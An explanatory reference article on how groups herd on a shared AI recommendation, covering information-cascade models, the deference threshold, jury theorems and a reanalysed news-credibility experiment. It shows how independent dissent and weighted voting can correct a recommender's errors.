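# How independent dissent limits herding when groups follow incorrect automated advice

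## What does it mean for a group to herd on automated advice?

Herding occurs when members of a group converge on one choice because they follow a common source or each other. Economists began to model it in earnest in the early 1990s, with examples such as diners choosing a restaurant and physicians adopting a fashionable operation. Automated advice gives a group a common source before anyone has chosen. For example, a social media platform may attach an AI-generated credibility label to a news story, and every reader who then judges the story sees the same label. If the label is wrong, it can mislead all of them, and their agreement looks like confirmation by many people although it repeats one source. A minority who keep acting on their own knowledge, however imperfect, may limit such errors.

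### Eleven reviewers and one recommender

Suppose eleven reviewers have to judge a yes-or-no question, such as whether a news story is true, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the outset. They all see the output of a *recommender*, an automated system that gives every member of a group the same advice on a question. This recommender is right 85% of the time, so its accuracy, *a*, is 0.85. Each reviewer also has a *private signal*, which is what they know or perceive apart from the recommender and the other reviewers. A reviewer relying on that signal alone would be right 70% of the time, so its accuracy, *q*, is 0.70.

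*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of accuracies to illustrate a model of credibility labels. It also analyses data from an experiment in which people judged news stories in sequences of eleven. The gap between AI and human accuracy was wider there than in the example. The AI was right on 75% of the stories, while people's unaided impressions, measured in a pilot study, were right about 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

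If a reviewer's mistakes have nothing to do with the recommender's, 1,000 questions divide up as follows. (The figures for the eleven reviewers, here and below, are calculations made for this reference.)

| | Private signal right | Private signal wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender right | 595 | 255 | 850 |
| Recommender wrong | 105 | 45 | 150 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Out of 1,000 questions, a reviewer who ignores the recommender gets 700 right, and one who always copies it gets 850 right. The reviewer's private signal and the recommendation agree on 640 questions, so the choice makes no difference there. They conflict on the other 360, where the recommendation is right 255 times and the signal 105 times. A reviewer who sees a conflict and knows both accuracies should therefore give the recommendation a 71% chance of being right, so following it doesn't require laziness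 or gullibility. A group member whose choice depends on the recommender or on earlier choices is a *follower*, and a follower's private signal may go unused.

If all eleven reviewers reason this way, they are all right on the same 850 questions and all wrong on the same 150, so the group errs in 15% of cases, exactly as often as the recommender. On each of those 150 questions, an average of between seven and eight reviewers hold a private signal that points to the correct answer, but they give the recommender's answer instead. If they had all used their own signals, a majority vote would have been right about 92% of the time.

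This group is right 85% of the time overall, but its accuracy depends entirely on whether the recommender is right. *Preservation* is the chance that the group ends up right when the recommender is right, and *correction* is the chance that it ends up right when the recommender is wrong. For eleven followers, preservation is 100% and correction is zero.

### Weighing evidence in log-odds

Comparing a recommendation with a private signal is easier on a scale where evidence adds up. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Even chances give log-odds of zero. A source that is right 85% of the time gives odds of 0.85 to 0.15, or 5.67 to 1, and the logarithm of 5.67 is about 1.73. A source that is right 70% of the time gives odds of 2.33 to 1 and log-odds of about 0.85. (That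 this last figure has the same digits as the recommender's accuracy is a coincidence.)

Evidence for "yes" counts as positive, evidence for "no" counts as negative, and independent pieces of evidence add. If a reviewer sees the recommendation "yes" but their own reading of the story points to "no", the sum is 1.73 minus 0.85, which comes to 0.89 with unrounded values. This is above zero, so "yes" is still the better answer. Converting 0.89 back into a probability gives 71%, as in the table.

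One recommendation carries about as much weight here as two private signals (1.73 / 0.85 ≈ 2). Members follow the recommendation from the start once it outweighs a single private signal. This point is the *deference threshold*, which Lu and colleagues call the Gateway. When "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, the threshold is *a* = *q*. The reviewers' recommender is well above it, but one with 71% accuracy would be above it too.

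Log-odds can be added only when the evidence comes from separate sources. An outsider who sees eleven reviewers answer "yes" and treats their answers as eleven private signals will add log-odds of 0.85 eleven times and get odds of about 11,000 to 1. If all eleven were just following the automated recommendation, the correct odds are those of the recommendation alone, less than 6 to 1. Each additional follower makes the outsider's overestimate larger, because followers add no evidence.

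### How a herd forms without a recommender

A group can get stuck on an error even without automated advice. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently showed how this happens among people who reason correctly and have no wish to conform. The idea is usually explained with a classroom urn experiment that appears in neither paper, but which Peres, Rácz and colleagues describe in *How fragile are information cascades?* (2018).

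An experimenter places an urn with three balls in front of a class. The urn is equally likely to hold two blue balls and one yellow or two yellow and one blue. The students come forward one at a time. Each draws a ball, looks at it without showing the others, puts it back, and announces a guess about the majority colour. Each draw is therefore a private signal that matches the majority colour two thirds of the time.

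The first student has only one draw to go on and announces its colour. Suppose it is blue. The second student can infer that the first drew blue. If the second student also draws blue, they say "blue". If they draw yellow, the two draws cancel out, and under the tie rule that Peres and colleagues assume, they go by their own draw and say "yellow". Either way, the announcement reveals what the second student drew.

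Suppose the first two announcements were both "blue" and the third student draws yellow. With two blue draws and one yellow, blue is still twice as likely as yellow to be the majority, so the student says "blue". The student would also have said "blue" after drawing blue, so the fourth student learns nothing from the third announcement. The fourth student is therefore in the same position as the third and also says "blue", as does everyone afterwards. This is an *information cascade*, a state in which each new member makes the same choice regardless of their private signal, so the choices reveal nothing new.

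If the urn is mostly yellow, the first two students both draw blue with a probability of one in nine, and the whole class is then wrong however many students follow. They both draw yellow with a probability of four in nine. Otherwise their guesses differ and cancel out, and the third student starts afresh. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), gives the eventual chance of a correct cascade as *q*² divided by *q*² + (1 − *q*)², where *q* is the accuracy of one person guessing alone. For the urn this comes to 80%, compared with 67% for a student guessing alone, which is a small gain from thirty draws. For people with the reviewers' accuracy of 70%, the formula gives 84.5%, so a long line of such reviewers with no recommender would end up almost exactly as reliable as the recommender.

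The chance of a correct cascade depends on how people break ties. In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, a person facing balanced evidence tosses a coin instead of following their private signal. Two "blue" announcements then no longer guarantee two blue draws, but they still start a cascade. This rule lowers the chance of a correct cascade in the urn game from 80% to 71%. If the second student follows their own signal in a tie instead, they are just as likely to be right, and everyone later in the line becomes more accurate.

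Banerjee gives a starker example. A hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B, and general knowledge favours A by 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine of them hold a private signal for B, but the one whose signal favours A goes first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so the slight general preference decides and the second person enters A. All the others do the same. The 51% acts like a very weak recommender that everybody has consulted, and it is enough to override 99 signals. Banerjee then supposes that the second person always follows the private signal, and so enters B. The third person now sees one signal for each restaurant, adds another for B, and goes there. The rest follow, so one early independent choice is enough to correct the group.

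Writers often use "herd" and "cascade" interchangeably, but the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguishes them. A herd forms whenever everyone acts alike, whereas a cascade requires people to act regardless of their private signals. People can therefore herd without a cascade. For example, on about 2% of questions all eleven reviewers would hold a correct private signal, and they would give the same answer even if each had worked alone. Choices alone cannot show whether a cascade has occurred, so Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, also elicited participants' beliefs.

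### Being independent, disagreeing and being right

An *independent* is a member who acts on the private signal alone, whether or not it agrees with the recommender. *Dissent* is a visible choice against the recommendation or the majority. In the table of 1,000 questions, an independent reviewer agrees with the recommender on 640 and dissents on 360. A lone dissenter against a good recommender is usually wrong, as the reviewer is in 255 of those 360 dissents. Dissent is still useful to the others because it reveals a private signal that following would have hidden, and several such signals together can outweigh the recommendation.

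An independent member's agreement is also evidence, but it is hard to use because it looks the same as a follower's. Unless the others know who judged alone, they cannot tell which "yes" answers to count.

Some group members disagree without being independent. Abramiuk-Szurlej (2025), in *The impact of anticonformity on the diffusion of innovation*, distinguishes acting on one's own judgement from anticonformity, the deliberate choice to oppose the group. *Inflexibility and independence* (2015), a physics paper on how opinions spread, points out that a pure anticonformist depends on others just as a pure conformist does. A reviewer who always contradicted the recommender would be right on 150 questions in 1,000, but the answers would contain no private signal, because anyone who knew the habit could predict them from the recommendation. Contrarians can still change what a group does. In the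 model that Abramiuk-Szurlej analyses, a moderate share of them helps an innovation to spread where it would otherwise have stalled. But adopting the innovation is neither correct nor incorrect in that model, so the result doesn't show whether contrarians move a group to a better position.

People who act alone can still make the same mistakes. Two reviewers who never look at the recommender may both have read the same misleading article. Their mistakes are then *correlated errors*, which tend to occur together because the people or systems making them share a source, a method or training data. The table assumes that the reviewer's errors are not correlated with the recommender's. If a reviewer's private impression comes from the same material that misled the recommender, the reviewer's private signal will be correct for fewer than 105 of the 150 wrong recommendations.

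### Voting at once, deciding in turn and discussing

How a group votes determines how its members can come to make the same error. If the eleven reviewers vote at the same moment, nobody can copy a neighbour, and a shared mistake needs a shared cause. Condorcet's eighteenth-century argument for trusting majorities rules out such causes by assuming that votes are independent. If voters also do better than chance, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Dietrich and List object in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that voters often rely on the same evidence, as jurors arguably do in every courtroom. A recommender is shared evidence in a very compact form, and secret, simultaneous voting does not remove it.

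When members decide in turn and see the earlier choices, they can use those choices as evidence, so the order of their private draws can change the group's answer. In the urn class, two blue draws followed by two yellow ones lead to a "blue" cascade, while the reverse order leads to a "yellow" one. With a strong recommender, earlier choices hardly have a chance to build up this way, because the first reviewer already follows the recommendation.

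Discussion differs from both because members can share what they know as well as what they chose. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare a line of people who see only their predecessors' actions with a line who also see the private signals behind those actions. In the second line, a long enough run of contrary signals always reverses the group's choice, because later members see each signal even when its owner acts against it. Eleven reviewers who shared all their signals, and weighed them correctly against the recommendation, would overrule it whenever at least seven signals pointed the other way. They would be right about 95% of the time, ten percentage points more often than eleven followers. Few groups share information this fully in meetings. A reviewer who has already adopted the recommendation may report only a verdict, and a colleague who hears it will then count the recommendation twice.

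## How does one shared recommendation lock a group into an error?

A reviewer who answers after others can use the recommendation, the earlier answers and a private signal. Lu and colleagues combine all three in a model. Its main difference from the urn game is that everyone in the line sees the same recommendation before anyone answers. If the recommender is good enough, this shared recommendation prevents the answers from revealing any private signals.

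### Adding up the evidence

Let *L(a)* be the log-odds of one recommendation and *L(q)* those of one private signal. The reviewers share a running total of public evidence. It starts at +*L(a)* if the recommendation is "yes" and −*L(a)* if it is "no", and each answer then adds whatever it reveals about the private signal behind it. Each reviewer in turn takes this total, adds *L(q)* if their own signal points to "yes" or subtracts it if "no", and answers "yes" if the result is above zero.

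A reviewer's answer is informative only while the public total lies between −*L(q)* and +*L(q)*. Within that range, the reviewer's private signal determines the answer, so later reviewers can infer the signal, and the total moves by *L(q)* in its direction. Once the total reaches either end of the range, one private signal can no longer change the answer. The answer then gives later reviewers no new information, so the total stays the same for the next reviewer. This is an information cascade, and it continues however many reviewers join.

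The deference threshold follows directly. If *a* is at least *q*, then *L(a)* is at least *L(q)*, and the public total is already at or beyond the edge of the band before the first reviewer has spoken. With the 85% recommender and the 70% reviewers, a recommendation of "yes" puts the total at 1.73, while the band ends at 0.85. The first reviewer says "yes" whatever their private signal is. The second reviewer knows this, learns nothing from the answer, and faces a total of 1.73 again, as does everyone afterwards. A cascade in the urn class at least rests on two students' draws, but this one contains no private signal at all. (If *a* exactly equals *q*, a reviewer with a contrary signal faces a tie, and Lu and colleagues assume that the recommendation wins it.)

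The accuracy a label needs to override a reader's private signal changes when one answer is more likely beforehand. If readers start out 62% confident that a story is true (0.5 in log-odds) and their private signals are 70% accurate, the first reader will follow a "true" label regardless of their signal if the label is at least 59% accurate. A "false" label would have to be at least 79% accurate to have the same effect. A label that is less accurate than readers' own signals can therefore start a cascade if it confirms what they already expect.

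### What happens below the threshold

Suppose now the recommender is right only 60% of the time, so its "yes" starts the public total at 0.41. This is inside the band, so the first reviewer acts on the private signal. If that signal is also "yes", the total rises to 1.25 and the group locks in on "yes". If it is "no", the reviewer dissents and the total falls to −0.44, still inside the band, so the second reviewer also acts on a private signal. A second "no" takes the total to −1.29, and the group locks in on "no". A "yes" returns it to 0.41, where it started.

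The recommended answer thus needs only one supporter to lock in, while the opposite answer needs two dissenters in a row. Every recommender below the threshold gives its answer this same head start, whether it is right 51% or 69% of the time.

The chances of preservation and correction follow from these steps. Call the chance of correction *C*, and suppose the recommender is wrong. To correct it, the first reviewer must hold a correct signal, which has probability *q*. The next reviewer then either holds a correct signal too, which completes the correction, or holds a wrong one, which returns the group to the start with the same chance *C* as before. So *C* = *q*(*q* + (1 − *q*)*C*), which gives

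*C* = *q*² / (1 − *q* + *q*²).

If the recommender is right, one correct signal is enough. Otherwise the group needs a wrong signal followed by a correct one to get back to the start. The chance of preservation, *V*, therefore satisfies *V* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*qV*, which gives

*V* = *q* / (1 − *q* + *q*²).

For reviewers with 70% accuracy, preservation is about 0.89 and correction is about 0.62. Above the threshold, these values are 1 and 0. The table gives the results for three levels of private accuracy. Its last two columns, calculated for this reference from the same formulas, show the group's overall accuracy when the recommender is just below the threshold and when it has just reached it.

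| Private accuracy *q* | Preservation below threshold | Correction below threshold | Group accuracy just below threshold | Group accuracy at threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 79% | 47% | 66% | 60% |
| 70% | 89% | 62% | 81% | 70% |
| 80% | 95% | 76% | 91% | 80% |

Even below the threshold, groups use very little of what their members know. With 70% accuracy, an average of 1.65 reviewers act on their private signals before the cascade begins if the recommender is right, and 2.15 if it is wrong. In either case, the hundredth reviewer adds nothing. Because cascades take slightly longer to begin when the recommendation is wrong, Lu and colleagues suggest using slow agreement as a trigger for expert review.

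### Why a better recommender's errors are harder to correct

Suppose a developer improves a recommender from 69% to 71% accuracy, and its users have private signals that are 70% accurate. This crosses the deference threshold, so users stop acting on their own signals. The rate at which the group corrects the recommender's errors drops from 62% to zero, and the group's overall accuracy falls from 80% to 71% (calculated from the formulas above).

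Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a general tendency they call countervailing adjustment. Better public information makes people disregard their private signals sooner, which leaves later members less to learn from. A public signal only slightly better than the private ones can therefore make a group less accurate than it would be with no public signal. A much better one can still help, because its accuracy makes up for the lost private signals.

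In the model, the group never corrects the recommender's errors when the recommender's accuracy is above the threshold. Raising accuracy further increases the contrary evidence needed to change the group's mind. The table shows how many private signals contradicting a wrong recommendation must be published, one after another, before the next reviewer goes back to acting on their own signal. It also shows how often eleven reviewers would overrule an error if they pooled all their signals and weighed them properly against the recommendation. All figures were calculated for this reference, assuming 70% private accuracy and independent errors.

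| Recommender's accuracy | Contrary signals needed to reopen the question | Errors that a pooling group overrules | Errors left per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 1 | 79% | 61 |
| 85% | 2 | 79% | 32 |
| 95% | 3 | 57% | 22 |
| 99% | 5 | 31% | 7 |

The pooling group reasons correctly. When a recommender that is right 99% of the time disagrees with eight of eleven reviewers, it is still more likely to be right than they are. As the recommender improves, the group therefore leaves a larger share of its errors uncorrected, although the number of such errors falls.

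The drop at the threshold is sudden partly because the basic model simplifies the recommender's output to a yes or a no. Lu and colleagues also analyse a recommender that gives a score. Stories with extreme scores start a cascade with the first reader, because the score outweighs the reader's private signal, while middling scores leave room for private judgement. As the scores become more informative, immediate cascades gradually become more common.

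People also may not know how accurate the recommender is. A cascade starts when they believe it is accurate enough to defer to, but its actual accuracy determines how often the cascade is right. In simulations where people's private judgments were 70% accurate, Lu and colleagues found that people who did not overrate a 55% accurate recommender were right about 77% of the time, while those who overrated it enough to defer were right only 55% of the time. Underrating a good recommender also lowers accuracy. By the formulas above, people who treat a 95% accurate recommender as weak evidence are right 87% of the time, but they would be right 95% of the time if they simply copied it. With an 85% accurate recommender, the two policies do about equally well, because deferring starts to improve the group's accuracy when the recommender is about 84.5% accurate.

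A strong recommender can also change the direction of a group that has already settled on an answer. In another simulation, Lu and colleagues let people judge for a while without advice and then introduced an 85% recommendation. Everyone who judged after that followed it, however late it came, because it was worth about two private signals and the evidence behind the existing cascade was worth only one. If it came after the halfway point, most judgments in the full record still favoured the old answer, so an observer who looked only at the vote count would miss the change.

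### Why agreement misleads an observer

The reviewers in this model know how much evidence each answer adds, but an outsider who treats every answer as an independent judgement does not. That outsider would put the odds that the answer is right at about 11,000 to 1 after eleven matching answers and about 23 million to 1 after twenty, while the correct odds remain those given by the recommendation alone.

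Lu and colleagues prove that this gap grows linearly in log-odds. Above the threshold, the outsider's excess confidence after *N* answers is *N* × *L(q)* − *L(a)*. Below the threshold, it grows just as fast once a cascade has begun, because further answers again add no evidence. The genuine evidence in that case is the recommendation and the few private signals that came before the cascade. With a 60% recommender, that evidence settles at odds of about 3.5 to 1. This kind of overconfidence can therefore arise without a recommender, but a strong one leaves no independent human evidence behind the agreement.

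Group members can make the outsider's mistake too. Eyster and Rabin (2010) model people who assume that everyone ahead of them acted on a private signal alone. After watching 100 people walk into a restaurant, fully rational diners infer at most two signals in its favour, whereas naive diners infer 100. The error compounds when people state how confident they are. The third person then counts the first person's signal twice, the fourth counts it four times, and the number keeps doubling. In a simulation with enough information for rational people to always find the truth eventually, naive people became fully confident of the wrong answer 11% of the time. A rational group that is 99% confident is right 99% of the time, so only the naive model can explain groups that are often both certain and wrong.

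Counting the same signals more than once is far from universal in the laboratory. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker asked participants to estimate the sum of everyone's signals so far, including their own. Each participant could see the previous person's estimate and only had to add their own signal to it. About 75% did so, and the other 25% counted some signals more than once. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) also finds that people overlook such repetition, and it cites a field experiment by Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri with the same result. Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues got a different result in *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*. Their participants stated beliefs about the value of a good after seeing earlier statements and a private signal, and overconfidence in their own signals fitted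 their behaviour better than over-counting of other people's. But laboratory participants know the rules of the game, and someone who sees upvotes under a news story without knowing that every voter saw the same label first has much less chance of avoiding the mistake.

Lu and colleagues assume that the recommendation comes from outside the group and never changes. But developers often train AI systems on what people write, and some of those people have already used such systems. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback loop. Each person repeatedly averages their contacts' beliefs with an AI system's output, which keeps moving towards a weighted average of everyone's current beliefs. The benchmark is the plain average of everyone's initial private signals.

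Everyone in this model ends up with the same belief, but it can lie further from that average than it would have without the AI. If the system updates slowly, its designers can choose training weights that improve the group's belief across a wide range of social networks. If it updates too quickly, hardly any choice of weights does this, because the system keeps training on beliefs it has just shaped. People in this model average opinions mechanically and never enter a cascade, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the line of reviewers. But it suggests that a recommender that learns from its followers may count their agreement as confirmation.

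### What people did in 480 sequences of news judgements

To see how closely people behave like the reviewers in the model, Lu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that Lu, Li and colleagues had reported in *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* (2022). The participants were 538 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant judged ten short news stories about COVID-19 from a set of 20 true and 20 false ones. For each story, they gave a first judgement, looked at the final judgements of the people before them, and then gave their own final judgement. They earned five cents for every correct final judgement if they got more than 60% right.

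The experiment had 160 sequences without AI advice, 160 in which participants saw an AI prediction before their first judgement, and 160 in which they saw it afterwards, together with the earlier judgements. Nearly all the sequences had eleven people. The researchers tuned the AI to be right on 75% of the stories so that they could observe many responses to wrong advice.

Since people's unaided accuracy was only about 51.5%, the AI's accuracy was far above the deference threshold. People who knew both accuracies and reasoned perfectly would all have copied the AI, but the actual participants did not all do so. The first person in a sequence gave the same answer as the AI about 65% of the time, and the rate stayed between 56% and 71% at every later position. All eleven people agreed with the AI in only 4% of the sequences that showed it first and 12% of those that showed it later.

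Wrong AI advice still made groups more likely to err. When the advice was right, the majority was right in 71% of sequences, whether people saw it first or later. When the advice was wrong, the majority was right in 33% of sequences where people saw it first and 38% where they saw it later. Without AI advice, majorities were right about 54% of the time, the rate expected if eleven people each judged independently with 51.5% accuracy (a calculation made for this reference).

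These results are far from the 100% preservation and 0% correction that the model gives for perfect reasoners above the threshold. They are much closer to its values below the threshold, such as 69% preservation and 35% correction for a private accuracy of 51.5%. This comparison, also made for this reference, is rough because the formulas describe completed cascades, while the data are majorities among eleven rather inconsistent people. But it suggests that the participants treated the AI as a weak hint.

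The weights that Lu and colleagues estimated from participants' choices support this reading. Among people who saw the AI's prediction after their first judgement, one prediction carried on average 0.49 times the weight of a private impression (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67). A person defers from the start only if this ratio is at least 1. The average participant was therefore below the threshold, although the measured accuracies implied a ratio well above it.

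Earlier experiments also found that people are reluctant to abandon their own signal. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 of them and found that the average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds would have justified it. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, in a 2013 comment on Weizsäcker, confirmed the deviation but found it significantly smaller. In the news experiment, when a participant's impression conflicted with the AI's prediction, the odds were about 2.8 to 1 that the impression was wrong, yet the average participant still gave their own impression more weight than the prediction. Participants learned which stories were true only after finishing all ten, so they had little chance to learn how accurate the AI was.

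Participants varied widely around this average. When Lu and colleagues sorted them into classes by their choices, about 46% gave their own impression much more weight than the AI. About 20% belonged to a class that gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, with an estimated ratio of 1.8. The remaining 34% fit neither group clearly. In the sequences without AI, no class gave a single earlier judgement as much weight as their own impression, so the AI was the only single source that some participants followed over their own judgement.

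A minority of this kind can make a group much worse at correcting errors. Lu and colleagues simulated a line of people who were each right 70% of the time on their own, with a recommender that was right 85% of the time. When 40% of the people gave the recommender far too much weight and 60% gave it too little, the group corrected only 19% of the recommender's errors, compared with 62% when everyone stayed below the threshold. Giving different people independently produced recommendations raised the figure to 99% in the simulation.

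### Showing the advice first

Participants who saw the AI's prediction before forming an impression gave it as much weight as about 6.1 earlier judgements by other people, compared with about 3.5 for those who saw it afterwards. Lu and colleagues conclude that early advice anchors people's judgement more strongly. In the 2022 analysis by Lu and colleagues, people's first impressions also agreed with the AI significantly more often when they had already seen its prediction.

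The evidence that this changes the final outcome is weaker. The 2022 paper found that the presence of advice affected final accuracy but its timing made no clear difference, and a second experiment with another 1,098 workers led to the same conclusion. The larger ratio may also arise mostly because people who saw the AI first paid less attention to their predecessors. In the pooled estimates, the coefficient for the AI was nearly the same whether people saw it first (0.47) or later (0.42), while the coefficient for earlier judgements was 1.41 for those who saw the AI first and 2.18 for those who saw it later. This interpretation is tentative, because the method identifies ratios within each group and the overall scale of the coefficients may differ between groups.

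The second experiment also compared people who could see earlier judgements with people who could not. When the advice came first, it had a larger effect on those who could see the earlier judgements. This fits the idea that a shared recommendation influences people both directly and through the choices of others who have already seen it.

### How far one dataset can go

All the estimated weights come from the first experiment, which had one topic, one pool of workers and only 40 stories. The AI was wrong about ten of them, and the correction rates of 33% and 38% correspond to 13 and 15 sequences out of 40, so a few unusual stories could have shifted these rates considerably. Each person also appears in about ten sequences, so the 480 sequences are not 480 separate groups.

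The experiment showed that most people gave the AI less weight than the threshold requires. But it kept the AI's accuracy fixed and did not deliberately vary the participants' accuracy, so it cannot show whether a group's behaviour changes abruptly when a recommender crosses the threshold. Lu and colleagues call for experiments that vary both accuracies.

The data support part of the prediction about overconfident observers. An observer who treated every judgement as independent would have grown steadily more confident in the majority's answer, by about 0.03 in log-odds per person. The model gives 0.061 for people who are 51.5% accurate, and Lu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to participants who did not conform. But the sequences are too short to show how far this confidence would eventually exceed the real evidence. Because private impressions are so close to chance, eleven agreeing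 judgements, counted as independent, add up to less evidence than one AI prediction. The over-counted evidence would exceed the AI's only after about 18 people.

The participants' impressions were probably not independent either. Agreement with the AI varied from 12% on one story to 100% on another, a spread more than three times as large as chance would produce. About a third of the sequences settled on the answer opposite to the AI's, whether or not the AI was right. Evidently, most readers judged some stories true or false for shared reasons. The formulas for correction assume that each new private signal is independent evidence, but if readers tend to misjudge the same stories, several dissenters in a row may be making the same mistake.

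## Can a minority outvote those who follow the recommender?

In a simultaneous vote under majority rule, a minority of independent voters cannot outvote those who follow a wrong recommendation, however good the minority's judgement. No cascade can form when everyone votes at once, so the independents' votes still reflect their private signals. But each follower's copy of the recommendation counts as a full vote, so the group decides correctly only if the independents who vote correctly are a majority of the whole group. A minority can still correct some errors if the group gives votes different weights instead of counting them equally.

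### The jury theorem and the opinion leader

Condorcet set out his argument for majorities, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose a group with an odd number of members, *n*, votes on a question with two possible answers. Each member is right with the same probability *q*, which is above one half, and one member's being right makes no other member more or less likely to be right. The majority's chance of being right, which approaches certainty as the group grows, is then the sum of

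C(*n*, *h*) × *q*^*h* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *h*)

over every number of correct votes *h* that is large enough to win, where C(*n*, *h*) is the number of ways to pick *h* members out of *n*. For reviewers who are right 70% of the time, this gives 78% for a group of three, 84% for five and 92% for eleven. Convergence is faster with better voters. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, give the case of voters with 80% accuracy, of whom thirteen are enough to pass 99%.

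A shared recommender violates the independence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* classes such influences as common causes, along with shared witness reports and a noisy or overheated courtroom.

The standard model of voters following a recommender comes from Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*. An "opinion leader" plays the recommender's part. Each voter adopts the leader's view with a fixed probability and otherwise votes on a private signal. According to Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, the leader in this version is exactly as accurate as the voters.

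Following a leader who is only as accurate as the voters leaves each voter's accuracy unchanged but can make the majority much less accurate. In a calculation made for this report, eleven voters and a leader are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right 92% of the time if nobody follows the leader, 86% if each voter follows on a quarter of questions, 74% if they follow on half, and 70% if they always follow.

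### How many independents a large group needs

A recommender can also be more accurate than the voters. In *An epistemic theory of democracy* (2018), Goodin and Spiekermann allow the leader's accuracy to differ from the voters' and find a threshold beyond which the jury theorem fails.

Let *f* be the probability that a member copies the recommender on a given question. When the recommender is wrong, a member votes correctly only by not copying and then holding a correct signal, which has probability (1 − *f*)*q*. In a large group the share of correct votes settles close to this figure, so the majority is right only if (1 − *f*)*q* is above one half. Rearranged, the condition is

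*f* < 1 − 1/(2*q*).

For *q* = 0.7, the limit is about 29%. A large enough group corrects practically all of the recommender's errors if the share of members who copy it is below this limit. If the share is higher, the group corrects practically none, and its accuracy drops to the recommender's. There is no limit when the recommender is right, because copying then only adds correct votes.

The same limit applies if some members always copy and the rest never do. Independents must then make up more than 71% of a large group. More accurate independents can prevail with a smaller share, but they still need a majority. They must make up more than 62.5% of the group if they are right 80% of the time, and more than half even if they are infallible. Goodin and Spiekermann's limit on following falls to 9% when voters are 55% accurate, and it would be under 3% at the 51.5% accuracy that Lu and colleagues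 measured for news readers.

The recommender's own accuracy, *a*, does not appear in the condition. It determines how often the group will need correcting, but once the recommender has made an error, only the rate of following and the quality of the private signals matter.

If members follow the recommender more often than the limit allows, adding members makes correction less likely. Reviewers who copy on half of all questions each vote correctly on 35% of the recommender's errors. A majority of eleven still corrects 15% of those errors by chance, but a majority of 101 corrects only about one in a thousand. Below the limit, extra members help, but the group may have to be very large. Karge and colleagues derive a number of voters that always suffices for a chosen accuracy. For voters who are right 70% of the time on their own, and a 95% chance that the group is right, their formula gives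 89 voters if each follows on 10% of questions, 417 at 20% and about 2,400 at 25%. Smaller groups may also reach 95%, since the formula assumes the worst case.

Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, works out the trade-off between following the recommender less and having more ability. He lets each voter follow at a different rate, but his guarantee depends only on the average rate. When the recommender is wrong, the expected lead of the correct answer, as a share of all votes, is (1 − *f*)(2*q* − 1) − *f*, where *f* is the average rate of following and *q* is the voters' private accuracy. If voters are right 70% of the time on their own and follow on a fifth of questions, the lead is 12 percentage points. Either raising their private accuracy to 75% or cutting the rate of following to about 14% would increase it to 20 points. A group worried about its recommender's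 mistakes can therefore gain as much from a fairly small cut in copying as from a considerable improvement in its members' knowledge.

### Counting the votes of eleven reviewers

Results for small groups can be calculated exactly. The figures in this subsection and the next were calculated for this reference, assuming that the recommender is 85% accurate, private signals are 70% accurate, and errors are independent.

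Suppose three of the eleven are independents and eight are followers. The followers decide the vote whether the recommender is right or wrong, and the independents can at most reduce the margin to eight against three. The group is therefore right 85% of the time, just as it would be if the independents had not voted. The same holds for four or five independents.

A sixth independent makes it possible to outvote the followers when the recommender is wrong, but only if all six independents hold a correct signal, which happens in 12% of the recommender's errors. With eight independents, only six need to be right, and the chance of at least that many is 55%. When the recommender is right, the three followers need only three more correct votes, which they get 99% of the time. Overall accuracy with eight independents is 0.85 × 0.989 + 0.15 × 0.552, or about 92%.

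That is almost the same as for eleven independents, and the best mixture lies in between. Nine independents and two followers are right 93.8% of the time, compared with 92.2% when nobody follows. This is because the recommendation is worth about two private signals in log-odds, so two followers give it roughly the right weight, while eight give it about four times that.

### Weighing the same votes

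A group that knows who judged independently can ignore the followers' votes, since they only repeat the recommendation. It can count the recommendation once, at 1.73 in log-odds, then add 0.85 for each independent member who agrees with it and subtract 0.85 for each who disagrees.

With three independents, the group overrules the recommender only if all three dissent. Their combined weight is then 2.54, which exceeds 1.73 and makes their answer right with odds of about 2.2 to 1. If only two dissent and the third agrees with the recommender, the net weight of the dissent is 0.85, and the recommendation stands. When the recommender is wrong, all three independents are right with a probability of 0.7³, or 34.3%. When it is right, all three are wrong with a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. The group's accuracy is therefore

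0.85 × 0.973 + 0.15 × 0.343 ≈ 0.879.

Across 1,000 questions, the group overrules the recommender about 74 times, correctly in 51 cases and wrongly in 23. With five independents, four dissents are enough to overrule it, and accuracy rises to 90.3%.

| Independents among eleven | Errors corrected by counting | Accuracy by counting | Errors corrected by weighing | Accuracy by weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
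| 3 | 0% | 85.0% | 34% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 0% | 85.0% | 53% | 90.3% |
| 7 | 33% | 89.6% | 65% | 92.3% |
| 9 | 73% | 93.8% | 73% | 93.8% |
| 11 | 92% | 92.2% | 79% | 95.0% |

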